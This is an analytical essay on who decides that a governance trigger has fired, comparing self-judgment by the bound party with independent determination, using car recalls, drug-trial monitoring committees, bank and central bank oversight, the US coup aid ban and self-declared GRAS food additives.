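# Who Decides That a Governance Trigger Has Fired: Self-Judgment and Independent Determination Compared

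## What does it mean to decide that a trigger has fired, and when is the decider independent?

A governance trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that calls for a stated action when it is met. When a bank's capital falls below a set ratio, the bank must raise money or shrink. When a fish stock drops below a set level, the fleet must catch less. Lawmakers and companies like such rules because they settle what to do before anyone knows who will lose by it. Someone still has to judge whether the condition has been met. That formal judgment is the determination, and whoever makes it is the determining body. The bound party is the person or organisation that must act or that bears the cost. The bound party is also the determining body in some fields, while in others an outsider makes the judgment, which may or may not be final. Auditing, clinical trials, banking, monetary and fiscal policy,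 global health, fisheries, food safety, doping control and AI development assign the judgment in different ways, which makes it possible to ask how much the choice of decider matters.

Carmakers in the United States largely judge for themselves whether a defect bears on safety. Once a manufacturer determines that it does, federal rules give the company five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, 2020). NHTSA can also make the determination itself. In September 2020 Ford recalled more than 600,000 vehicles over faulty rearview cameras. NHTSA investigated, and in November 2024 it announced a civil penalty of $165 million, the second largest in its history, because Ford had recalled the vehicles too late and had not supplied accurate and complete information.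 Nobody had reported a death or injury from the defect (Insurance Journal, 2024), and Ford did not admit liability (Automotive Dive).

A company that tests a new drug on seriously ill patients usually appoints a data monitoring committee to judge whether the trial should stop early. The committee is a group of outside clinicians and at least one statistician, who compare patients on the drug with patients in the control group while the trial is still running. The company does not see that comparison. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), members should have no significant tie to the sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial) apart from their pay for serving. If the drug looks harmful, useless or so effective that continuing would be wrong, the committee recommends stopping. The sponsor makes the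 final decision, so the committee's judgment is not quite final, and neither is the carmaker's in the first case.

### Measuring, determining, acting and overriding

The question "who decides?" covers at least four separate steps. Measuring means producing the evidence. Determining means comparing that evidence with the condition and concluding whether the condition holds. Acting means carrying out what the rule prescribes. Overriding means departing, with the authority to do so, from the determining body's finding or advice.

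A doping case can involve a different party at each step. A laboratory analyses the sample, a disciplinary panel finds a violation, the athlete's federation enforces the ban, and an appeal court can set the finding aside. In a drug trial, a blinded panel may first check whether each reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the protocol's definition. An independent statistician then compares the groups, the monitoring committee makes the determination, and the sponsor is responsible for acting on it and can override it. For car defects, the manufacturer collects the warranty claims, usually makes the determination and carries out the repair, but it has to petition NHTSA for an exemption on the ground that the defect is inconsequential for safety.

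Separating measurement from determination matters because an independent determination can rest on a measurement that isn't independent. A bank supervisor applying a capital threshold works largely from accounts that the bank drew up. If the bank is slow to write down its bad loans, the reported ratio stays above the threshold and the supervisor has no breach to declare. Making the rule more mechanical does not fix this, because it takes discretion away from the determining body and leaves it with whoever does the measuring. Conditions that call for judgment, such as whether a fault is "related to motor vehicle safety", give the determining body far more discretion. Trial committees also have some discretion, even with a statistical stopping rule in their charter, since the FDA expects them to weigh a drug's possible benefit before they recommend stopping for harm.

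### Four positions for the determining body

Four arrangements are possible for deciding whether a trigger has fired. The bound party can decide for itself, or an outsider it chooses and pays can decide. An independent body can give advice that someone else is free to reject, or it can make a binding decision, subject at most to appeal.

| Who makes the determination | Where the arrangement occurs |
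|---|---|
| The bound party itself | Carmakers judging their own defects; AI developers judging whether a model has crossed the developer's own danger threshold; governments judging their own budgets against a fiscal rule; sports federations trying their own athletes, as in the older doping system |
| An outsider whom the bound party chooses and pays | Company auditors; private food safety inspectors whom the producer hires |
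| An independent body that only advises | Data monitoring committees in drug trials; most fiscal councils; the World Health Organization's emergency committees; scientific bodies that advise ministers on catch limits or food risks |
| An independent body whose finding binds | Bank supervisors; central banks setting interest rates; doping tribunals outside the federations; the scientific committees whose catch ceilings US fishery councils may not exceed |

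The table combines the decider's distance from the bound party with the force of the finding. These can vary separately, so the table's order is not a ranking from bad to good. An auditor depends on the company for its fee, yet the company cannot rewrite the auditor's opinion. A monitoring committee is more distant from the party it monitors but can only make recommendations.

Some of the placements are also debatable. The sponsor appoints and pays the trial committee, which would put it in the second row if nothing else counted. It belongs in the third because the guidance rules out other financial ties and because the sponsor cannot see the comparison the committee rules on. Some sponsors use an internal committee instead, which is much closer to self-judgment. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a US body that works on trial methods, distinguishes internal from external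 committees in *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025). The party that pays the decider may also not be the one that chooses it. Ford's settlement required it to hire an outside assessor, but Insurance Journal reported that NHTSA would choose the assessor. Central banks are unusual in another way, since they both make the determination and act on it. They need distance from the government, which suffers politically when interest rates are high.

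### Five features of independence

Formal independence is the independence that a law or charter grants the determining body. Independence in practice is how free that body is from the bound party's influence when it decides. Both can be tested by looking at five features: appointment, removal, money, information and publication. For each feature, one can read the law or charter and then look at what people did.

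The rules on appointment show who picks the members, how long they serve, and whether they can serve again. Judging independence in practice also requires looking at whom the appointing party picks. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, and rated each appointee's independence using biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists. Stronger legal independence did not bring more independent governors. Where central banks had gained the freedom to set monetary policy, reforms meant to shield governors from politicians even went together with more political appointments. The researchers suspect that politicians who lose one means of influence turn to another. Their data cannot prove this motive, but the pattern is a good reason to examine actual appointments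 as well as the statute.

The power to remove a decider is a power to punish a finding after it is made. American law on removal changed on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court held that Congress may not shield members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, while in *Trump v. Cook* it kept a narrow protection for the Federal Reserve, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The bound party in product safety is a manufacturer, so a president's power to dismiss regulators weakens their independence from that party only if the manufacturer can get the president to use it, whereas the threat to a central bank is direct. Secure tenure is also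 only one of the features lawyers use to identify an independent agency. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, also looked for a multimember structure, partisan balance requirements, and authority over budgets and communication with Congress.

Funding can also affect whom the body is independent from. An agency funded by fees from the firms it regulates depends less on the finance ministry but may depend more on those firms. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, count fee income towards formal independence from politicians. They score independence in practice separately for politicians and regulated firms.

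Access to information can matter more than any of this. A trial's monitoring committee is usually the only oversight group that sees results by treatment group, so it knows more about them than the sponsor does. Few regulators have that advantage over the companies they watch. But the FDA warns that defining independence too rigidly may exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with the people running trials in their field. Its answer is to let sponsors and investigators speak to the committee in open sessions but keep them out of the closed ones.

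The last feature is the right to publish a finding without the bound party's consent. This right matters most for bodies that only advise, because a sponsor or minister can reject private advice without harming their reputation. Monitoring committees have little of this power because publishing interim results would bias the rest of the trial. The FDA may ask for the committee's records after the trial ends.

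How well does independence on paper predict independence in practice? Gilardi and Maggetti report scores for 16 European regulators, with practice judged by such signs as job moves between the agency and politics, the frequency of contacts with politicians, the partisanship of nominations, and politicians' influence on the budget. The line that best fits their data, for independence from politicians, is

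*independence in practice = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence*

with a standard error of 0.43 on the slope. Formal independence accounts for about 5% of the variation. Sweden supplies an exception in each direction, a finance regulator that is more independent on paper than in practice and a competition authority that is less so. Sixteen cases cannot settle the matter, though. An error that wide is compatible with no relation at all, and also with a one-for-one relation. What the figures do rule out is treating the statute as a measurement of the practice.

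*Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) concludes from a survey of research that political pressure often leads central banks to change their policies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed regulators and found that over half place no restrictions on the jobs their professional staff hold before or after working there, which the OECD links to conflicts of interest with industry. According to Armiento (2019), the OECD's guidance on undue influence covers staff behaviour, clarity of role, leadership and finance.

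Researchers often combine the formal features into one score. Romelli (2024), for example, rates central banks from 0 to 1 by averaging six dimensions with equal weight. An average is useful for comparing countries, but relying on it to judge a single body is risky because high ratings on some features can offset a low rating on another. A determining body with secure tenure, its own budget and no access to the data would score fairly well, yet it would miss every crossing that the bound party did not disclose.

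### Measuring whether the rule is kept

Independence is worth having only if it changes results. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2013) describe the belief in independent agencies as a bet that formal independence leads to actual independence, that actual independence affects decisions, and that those decisions affect outcomes. The table lists five measures of those outcomes. In it, a crossing is any occasion on which the condition was actually met.

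| Measure | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | The prescribed action follows when the condition holds | Crossings that led to the action, divided by all crossings |
| Delay | The time between the crossing and the determination | Days between the two dates, from a dated record of the evidence |
| Forbearance | Someone knowingly leaves a crossing undeclared or without its consequence | Crossings that internal records show people knew of and let pass, divided by all crossings |
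| Missed alarm | No determination, although the condition held | Crossings that nobody declared, divided by all crossings |
| False alarm | A determination, although the condition did not hold | Determinations that later evidence contradicts, divided by all determinations |

Suppose investigators review 100 cases and find 20 crossings. The determining body had declared 15 crossings, of which 12 were real, and action followed in 10 of those 12. Adherence is therefore 10 out of 20, or 50%. The body missed 8 of the 20 crossings (a missed-alarm rate of 40%), and 3 of its 15 declarations were false alarms (20%). If memos show that the body knew about 3 of the 8 crossings it never declared, those 3 and the 2 declared crossings that brought no action count as forbearance, for a total of 5 out of 20. A missed alarm counts as forbearance only if somebody knew about the crossing. An override is also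 forbearance if a minister accepts the finding and waives the consequence, but not if the minister honestly disputes the finding.

How long a decider can delay depends on when the deadline starts to run. As written, the American vehicle rule counts the five days from the manufacturer's own determination, so a manufacturer can postpone the deadline by postponing the determination. In a consent order, NHTSA instead counts from the day the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. Outsiders can check that date, at least roughly, because a defect report must include a chronology of when the warranty claims and field reports came in.

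Self-judgment could also look quite different depending on whether one counts safety recalls or the vehicles they affect. In NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), 874 of the year's 997 recalls are labeled "uninfluenced", which appears to mean that the manufacturer acted without pressure from the agency. The other 123 make up 12% of the recalls but cover half of the affected vehicles and equipment.

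False alarms are probably the hardest to count, because the action often destroys the evidence. When a trial stops early, nobody learns what the results from its remaining patients would have been. Missed alarms are also hard to count, because they leave no determination to look up. A company that does its own measuring, makes its own determinations and keeps its files closed will appear to have no missed alarms, while a field with inspectors, courts and open data will look worse, partly because people can see its failures. A fair comparison therefore needs evidence that the determining body did not produce, such as court files, later inspections or a fresh analysis of the original data.

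## Why should it matter who decides?

Two honest people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to declare a danger, simply because being wrong would have different consequences for each of them. A small numerical model shows how large their disagreement can get.

Suppose that a factory may be leaking something harmful. If the danger is real and nobody declares it, the total harm is 100. If somebody declares a danger that does not exist, the needless shutdown costs 20. Write *p* for the probability that the danger is real. Staying silent then costs 100*p* on average and declaring costs 20(1 − *p*). A neutral decider, who counts every cost in full no matter who bears it, declares once *p* exceeds 20/120, or about 17%. The same reasoning gives a threshold for any decider:

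*threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)*

Both losses here are the decider's own. The factory's owner pays for the whole shutdown but bears only a quarter of the harm, since the neighbours suffer the rest, and so waits until the probability of danger reaches 20/45, about 44%. An outside inspector would take the full blame for a missed leak, a loss of 100, but would also face angry owners and a hostile press after a false alarm, a loss of 50. The inspector therefore waits until the probability reaches 50/150, about 33%. Suppose the evidence builds up over five weeks, with the probability of danger at 10%, 18%, 26%, 35% and 46%.

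| Decider | Cost of a missed alarm to the decider | Cost of a false alarm to the decider | Threshold | Declares in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral decider | 100 | 20 | 17% | Week 2 |
| Owner (the bound party) | 25 | 20 | 44% | Week 5 |
| Outside inspector | 100 | 50 | 33% | Week 4 |

Having the inspector decide instead of the owner recovers one of the three weeks the owner would have lost. The inspector takes the neighbours' harm seriously but fears false alarms too much, so independence has removed one bias and left another. If the inspector's loss from a false alarm were 80, the threshold would be 80/180, the same 44% as the owner's, and independence would gain nothing. If the loss were only 5, the threshold would fall below 5% and the inspector would declare in week 1, sooner than the neutral decider.

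If the courts made the owner pay for half of the harm, the owner's threshold would drop to 20/70, about 29%, and the owner would declare in week 4, the same week as the inspector. Penalties for late reporting, like the one Ford paid, lower the threshold in the same way, so they can provide part of the benefit expected from an independent decision-maker.

The model is crude. It treats each week as a separate choice, although a real decider might wait because next week's evidence will be better. It also assumes that everyone sees the same evidence at the same time, which overstates how quickly outsiders would declare. A neutral outsider who received the data three weeks late would declare in week 5, no sooner than the owner.

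### Why an independent regulator might hesitate

Like the inspector, a bank regulator may fear blame. In 1993 Boot and Thakor argued that a regulator's concern for its reputation can delay the closure of failing banks. The public cannot directly observe how well a regulator monitors banks, so a closure looks like evidence of poor monitoring. Their later note, *Bank regulation and banking stability*, describes the result as a conflict of interest between regulators and taxpayers. It adds that regulators now have more tools for dealing with troubled banks, which makes the conflict more complicated to contain.

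This loss differs from the fear of a false alarm because the regulator suffers it even when the determination is correct. Suppose that a regulator weighs the two errors exactly as the neutral decider does but loses 20 in reputation from any declaration, right or wrong. The expected loss from declaring becomes 20(1 − *p*) + 20, and the threshold rises to 40/120, or 33%. Even a regulator who owns no bank shares and wants no job in banking would then declare two weeks late. Separating the regulator from the bound party does not reduce this delay, but making the regulator answer for the resulting losses might.

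A regulator may also have a more public-spirited motive for delay. If it closes one bank, depositors may start to doubt the other banks it approved. Theory can't show how much either motive influences regulators in practice.

### Which decisions suit unelected officials

Bank regulators are mostly appointed, and economists have studied when that is a good idea. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares three ways of making a public decision: by referendum, by a politician who must seek re-election, and by a "judge" who need not, a role that also covers appointed bureaucrats with secure tenure. The decision comes up twice, with two options each time, and voters favor the option they think is more likely to be right. Officials know which option is right, but some of them have different goals from the public.

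If the popular option is right 60% of the time and 70% of officials share the public's interests, two referendums produce 1.2 right decisions on average, and a judge who serves for both decisions produces 1.4. A politician who cares above all about staying in office produces 1.3, by taking the popular option first and acting on conviction only after re-election. This average always falls between the other two, so either referendums or the judge will always do better than such a politician. Elections beat the judge when politicians care more about the decision than about the office, because voters then have a chance to remove officials whose interests differ from theirs. Elections can also work well when voters find out quickly whether a decision was right.

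Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials are most useful where the public knows little about the question, information is hard to obtain and feedback is slow. Many governance triggers fit that description. Few voters can assess a fish stock, and the damage from a late determination may take years to appear. But Maskin and Tirole also conclude that elected officials should take the most important decisions, and that unelected ones should have less discretion. Together, these conclusions favour having politicians choose the condition and its consequence in advance, and an independent body determine only whether the condition holds.

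They also tentatively explain why most bodies that evaluate politicians are unelected. A monitor who had to please voters would be tempted to pander too, and so would do little to expose a politician who panders.

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), reach a similar view of technical tasks with a different argument. In their model, a politician needs to perform just well enough to win re-election, while a bureaucrat wants to look as talented as possible to colleagues and future employers. When people are very unsure how able the decider is, good results are stronger evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat works harder. The politician works less hard, because re-election then depends more on how talented the politician happens to be and less on effort.

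Concern for reputation therefore improves the bureaucrat's work in Alesina and Tabellini's model but makes Boot and Thakor's regulator hide bad news. The two findings are compatible because outsiders can see different things in each case. The bureaucrat is judged on results and makes less effort as those results become harder to interpret, but a bank regulator partly controls when a bad result becomes visible. I expect concern for reputation to help where outsiders can check the evidence, and to do harm where the determination is their first sign that the decider has failed.

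### The case for letting the bound party decide

The bound party usually knows most about its own affairs, but some of that knowledge is lost when it has to report to someone else. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an informed sender who reports to a receiver with different interests. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, such as "low" or "high". Under the paper's further assumptions, reports become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

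Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that someone who lacks information does better to let the informed party decide than to ask it for a report, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the uncertainty. Small biases distort reports far more than they distort decisions. Even keeping a veto usually makes the outcome worse unless the conflict is extreme. In some cases, an intermediary is the best choice.

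A trigger, however, calls for a yes or a no, and this changes the result. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) found that for such decisions, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the adviser's bias is small and the person advised has no other information. In the factory example, suppose a neutral outsider makes the final decision after seeing only the owner's report of "danger" or "no danger", and every probability of danger from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand. An owner who bears half of the harm reports danger when the probability is above 29%. A report of "no danger" then means an average probability of 14%, which is below the outsider's own threshold of 17%, so the outsider accepts the report and the owner has in effect decided. An owner who bears only a quarter of the harm reports danger above 44%. "No danger" then means an average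 of 22%, so the outsider declares that the trigger has fired whatever the owner reports.

An outsider without data either copies the bound party's judgment or ignores it. Garfagnini et al. also found that advice works better than delegation once the person receiving the advice has some information of their own. This is a strong argument for giving a determining body its own source of evidence.

In laboratory experiments, people are more honest than standard theory predicts, up to a point. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had managers choose among three projects when only the worker knew which was best. In three of four possible situations, manager and worker wanted the same project, and in the fourth their preferences were opposed. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it mainly when they clashed.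 This honesty helps managers more than it helps anyone policing a threshold, because interests clash when the threshold is crossed. A carmaker, for example, has no reason to lie about its cars unless they have defects.

Self-judgment may also encourage the bound party to gather information. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate works to learn which project is best, but a superior who also learns this can overrule the subordinate. If the superior has a 50% chance of being informed, the subordinate's reward for extra effort is half what it would be if the superior never learned anything. Subordinates may also communicate less if they fear that a well-informed superior will use the information against them. Leitner and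 Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, find a related effect in banking, where regulators rely on banks' own risk models. Closer monitoring leads a bank to produce less information.

This argument is weaker when applied to triggers. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate gains from finding a good project, but a company that investigates its own product may find only a reason to recall it. Giving that company the final word does not give it a reason to investigate. Having to convince someone else can even improve what an expert chooses to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that an expert who expects a decision-maker to discount self-serving advice may gather information that is equally useful to both, and that having the expert advise the decision-maker then works better than letting the expert decide.

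Speed is a stronger argument for self-judgment. A company's engineers can act on a test result the same day, while an outsider must first obtain the result and understand it. Aghion and Tirole note that urgency leaves a superior little time to investigate, which shifts real authority to the subordinate. An independent body in a hurry may therefore approve whatever the bound party proposes, adding formal approval and some delay but little scrutiny.

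Letting a company make the determination also gives it ownership of the result, which matters because its own staff have to carry out the remedy. It can hardly dispute a determination it made itself. If the scheme is voluntary, a company may also agree to join only if it keeps the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole make the general point that people accept an arrangement more readily if they keep control of the decisions that matter most to them.

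### Why raw comparisons mislead

Theoretical arguments support both sides, and comparisons between places with and without independent deciders are hard to interpret because governments and companies choose their own arrangements. Those most willing to keep a rule may also be the most willing to let an outsider enforce it.

Imagine 100 countries with the same fiscal rule. Fifty are willing to comply and keep the rule 80% of the time, and the other 50 are unwilling and keep it 40% of the time. Setting up an independent body has no effect on how often a country keeps the rule. If 40 of the willing countries and 10 of the unwilling ones set one up, adherence will average 72% in the countries with such a body and 48% in the rest. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly attribute the difference of 24 percentage points to independence.

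Several theories give reasons to expect this sorting. *Court of Public Opinion* (Stephenson 2004) models voters who force a government to respect a court's veto when the court's opposition to a law is more informative to them than the government's support for it. Courts in that model are strong because voters back them, and the same voters might restrain the government in other ways. *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies* (Guerriero 2008) predicts that a switch from appointing regulators to electing them is more likely where the technology for gathering information is less efficient. A comparison of elected and appointed regulators would then partly measure the quality of their information.

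Politicians also choose which tasks to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini argued in 2007 that politicians prefer to keep control of redistribution because handing out money helps them build a winning coalition. Their 2004 working paper, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, found that what politicians delegate generally differs from what would be best for society. Independent bodies may therefore look successful partly because politicians gave them the tasks that were easier to give up.

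The sorting can also run in the opposite direction. NHTSA required an outside assessor at Ford because Ford had recalled cars too late. If regulators impose independent oversight mainly on companies with poor records, those companies will look worse than companies without it, even if the oversight helps.

Undeclared crossings add a separate error to measured adherence, and it can reverse the ranking of two companies. Suppose two companies each cross a threshold 20 times. The first judges itself, declares 8 crossings and acts on all 8. An independent body monitors the second and declares 16 crossings, and the company acts on 12. If only declared crossings count, the first company's adherence is 100% and the second's is 75%. If all 20 count, the figures are 40% and 60%.

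Random assignment handles the sorting problem best. If a lottery decides which companies get an independent judge, both groups should contain similar proportions of willing and unwilling companies. Researchers used this method with the auditors of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Rotation works almost as well when different deciders judge the same organisation in turn on a fixed schedule, as federal and state examiners do at some American banks. Because the bank stays the same while the examiner changes, a difference between the examiners' findings is hard to attribute to the bank.

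In India, an independent Finance Commission and a Planning Commission made up of politicians and members of government both distributed money to the states. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Stuti Khemani, who found that the independent commission's transfers followed the aims of fairness more closely. Differences between countries can't explain this result, but the two commissions did not distribute the same funds under the same instructions.

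Reforms are the most common source of evidence, since researchers can compare the years before and after a new body took over. But reforms often follow a crisis, and results tend to improve after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone changes the rules. A comparison group that went through the same crisis without the reform helps to separate the reform's effect from this recovery. A new inspectorate that searches harder will also record more crossings in its first year, which will make the reform seem to have worsened compliance.

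## What happens when the party bound by the trigger decides for itself?

A party that judges its own trigger can escape the consequence by never deciding, deciding years late, or promptly deciding that the condition does not apply. If it never decides, there is no date from which to measure a delay and no reasoning to dispute. If it decides late, outsiders can piece together the chronology if they get hold of the files. If it decides in its own favour, somebody else could check the finding, but often nobody does. In American law, examples of the three arise respectively under the ban on aid after coups, the duty to report car defects and the exemption from safety review for food ingredients.

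### The coup in Egypt

Section 7008 of the annual foreign aid law bars several kinds of aid to a country's government after a military coup or decree has removed its "duly elected head of government", or after a coup in which the military plays a decisive role. The State Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether these conditions are met. The executive branch uses aid, especially military aid, to influence other governments, and it would lose some of that influence if the ban applied. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) explains that the law sets no deadline for the decision, prescribes no form for it and does not define "duly elected".

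In July 2013 the Egyptian army deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The State Department issued no determination. Its spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, told reporters that the law did not require a formal one and that making one was not in the national interest. Congress accepted this and, from the 2014 budget year onward, made conditional aid available to Egypt regardless of other laws.

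Refusing to decide in such a case is a form of forbearance. The facts were public, and the department argued only that it did not have to say whether they met the condition. Silence also protected it better than a negative finding would have, because it gave critics no reasoning to dispute. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the department did explain why it had not applied the ban. It said the army's arrest and exile of the president was a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", partly because the legislature and judiciary had endorsed it. Congress later changed the provision's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état".

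The department has also applied the ban many times. The Congressional Research Service lists Sudan (1989), Thailand (2014), Mali (2020), Burma and Guinea (2021), Burkina Faso (2022), and Niger and Gabon (2023). The department made its finding on Burma a day after the army seized power, but took eleven weeks to make one on Niger. The United States had spent more than $100 million on a base in Niger, and U.S. officials at first avoided the word "coup", although Lawfare pointed out that the ban depends on the facts, whatever officials call them.

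The Congressional Research Service describes seven cases, in contrast to these eight, in which officials did not invoke the ban. Eight out of fifteen is not an adherence rate, because the seven are only examples and some are debatable. In Chad in 2021, for example, a military council took over after the president died in battle, so nobody had deposed him.

In Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010, officials suspended aid without invoking the law. They could then restart some programmes when they chose, whereas a formal finding would have prevented this until an elected government took office. They seem to have objected more to losing control than to stopping the aid. Congress loosened the rule in the 2023 budget year with a waiver that lets the Secretary of State exempt individual programmes on national security grounds. The department then applied the ban to Niger and Gabon, and first used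 the waiver in 2024 to give Gabon maritime security aid. This sequence fits the expectation that a decider will declare more readily when declaring restricts it less, but two cases cannot establish that the waiver caused the change.

The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should set a deadline or give independent third parties a role. A deadline alone might only produce more findings like the one on Honduras. A default would be harder to evade. Aid would stop after, say, 30 days unless the department published its reasons for finding no coup. An independent body could have declared a coup in Egypt, but Congress wanted the aid to continue and would probably have voted for an exemption. The main gain would have been requiring a public vote on that exemption from the start.

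### Nine years to a recall

General Motors (GM) took more than nine years to determine that an ignition switch that turned too easily was a safety defect. That determination started GM's five-day deadline for reporting the defect. A knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags.

The switch was faulty before the cars went on sale. GM required it to resist turning with at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The GM engineer responsible called it "the switch from hell" and approved it even though it did not meet that requirement. The entries from 2004 to 2006 in the table below are based on an internal chronology by General Motors (2014).

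| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2002 | An engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reports a torque as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres |
| October 2004 | An internal report warns that the key may turn while driving; GM later closes it without action |
| June 2005 | GM opens an investigation into stalling on the 23rd and closes it on the 28th |
| Late 2005 | A service bulletin advises lighter key chains and an insert for the key |
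| April 2006 | GM approves a stiffer switch but does not change the part number |
| February 2014 | GM begins the recall, which grows to about 2.6 million cars |
| May 2014 | GM agrees to pay a $35 million penalty for late reporting |

GM's engineers knew about the stalling throughout. They did not class it as a safety problem because they did not realise that turning the key also switched off the airbags, according to a summary of the company's later investigation published by the Senate Commerce Committee. They therefore treated the repair as a question of cost. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing quoted GM's conclusion that "none of the solutions represent an acceptable business case".

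GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate its faulty ignition switch. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) noted that one of the committees handling the switch included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would recognise effects on other systems, but nobody connected the switch to the airbags. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, he blamed ignorance and bureaucratic delay and found no deliberate cover-up. GM forced out 15 employees.

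The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, rejected this explanation in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. It objected that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect. Valukas was also chairman of a law firm that worked for GM. The case was mostly a missed alarm if Valukas was right that nobody understood the car had crossed the threshold, but it was forbearance if the Center was right. The engineers may well not have known about the airbag problem, but the company as a whole had every reason to know that a stalling car is dangerous.

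The penalty gave GM little reason to hurry. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* described the fine as the largest NHTSA had ever obtained in such a case, yet the fine was less than the $37.7 million estimated cost of new switches in an internal GM document. The same document put the cost of key inserts at $14.2 million and listed 23 allegations that front airbags had failed to deploy. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths, compared with the 13 the company had acknowledged in 2014.

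GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could be liable for punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal. The prospect of such costs should have lowered GM's threshold for declaring a defect, but liability can speed up a determination only if the people who make it know about the risk and take it seriously.

An outsider might not have been faster. NHTSA could have made the determination itself but did not, even though it had received complaints from owners whose ignition had switched off while they were driving. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM had also reported 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled vehicles to the agency by the end of 2013, though not all of them necessarily involved the switch. GM had better evidence than NHTSA, including the engineering reports and its own quiet change to the switch in 2006.

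### Ingredients that makers clear themselves

A new food additive in the United States normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. A 1958 law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. These substances must meet the same standard as additives, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the evidence for their safety must be public. But the manufacturer may decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS, and therefore that the trigger for premarket review has not fired. It does not have to tell the FDA.

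In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013) examined all 451 GRAS notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012 and classified the people who had judged each ingredient safe.

| Who judged the ingredient safe | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
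| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 | 0% |

One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 included at least one of the ten busiest panelists. In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, a defender of the system said critics should welcome the frequent involvement of such a distinguished toxicologist. Neltner and colleagues acknowledged that experienced panelists may know the criteria well. They did not test whether any decision was wrong, so their figures establish a conflict of interest but not that it biased the results.

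The FDA's responses offer a rough check on the results. The agency's cost-benefit analysis of reform, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, counts 1,215 notices that the agency had closed by March 2025. The FDA had no questions about 961 of them (79%) and found the basis for 23 (2%) insufficient. In the other 231 cases (19%), the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. Some of those companies may have expected a refusal, but a withdrawal does not show that an ingredient is unsafe.

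These figures cover only companies that notified the FDA. The FDA assumes that another 1,000 to 3,000 substances are on the market without a notice, with 2,000 as its main estimate. If 2% of those 2,000 lacked a sufficient basis, that would be about 40 substances. If every withdrawn notice is also counted as inadequate, the share rises to 21%, or about 420 substances. The true number could lie outside this range, because a company with weak evidence has more reason not to notify the agency.

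Some companies skip even the favourable determination that the law lets them make for themselves. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who drank caffeinated alcohol, the FDA asked four manufacturers whether they had concluded that this use of caffeine was generally recognized as safe (GRAS). None had. One later submitted a notice, which the agency found insufficient. The FDA warned all four to stop, and they appear to have removed the caffeine. Neltner and colleagues found no other case between 1997 and 2012 in which the agency asked for a determination that nobody had sent it.

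Federal reform began in March 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending self-declared GRAS status. The rule the agency proposed in August 2026 is narrower. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that companies would have to notify the FDA but could sell the ingredient before and during its review. The FDA acknowledges that it has no authority to require premarket approval for GRAS substances. It says it would consider a failure to notify when choosing which substances to review, but it does not say that the failure would by itself make a food unlawful.

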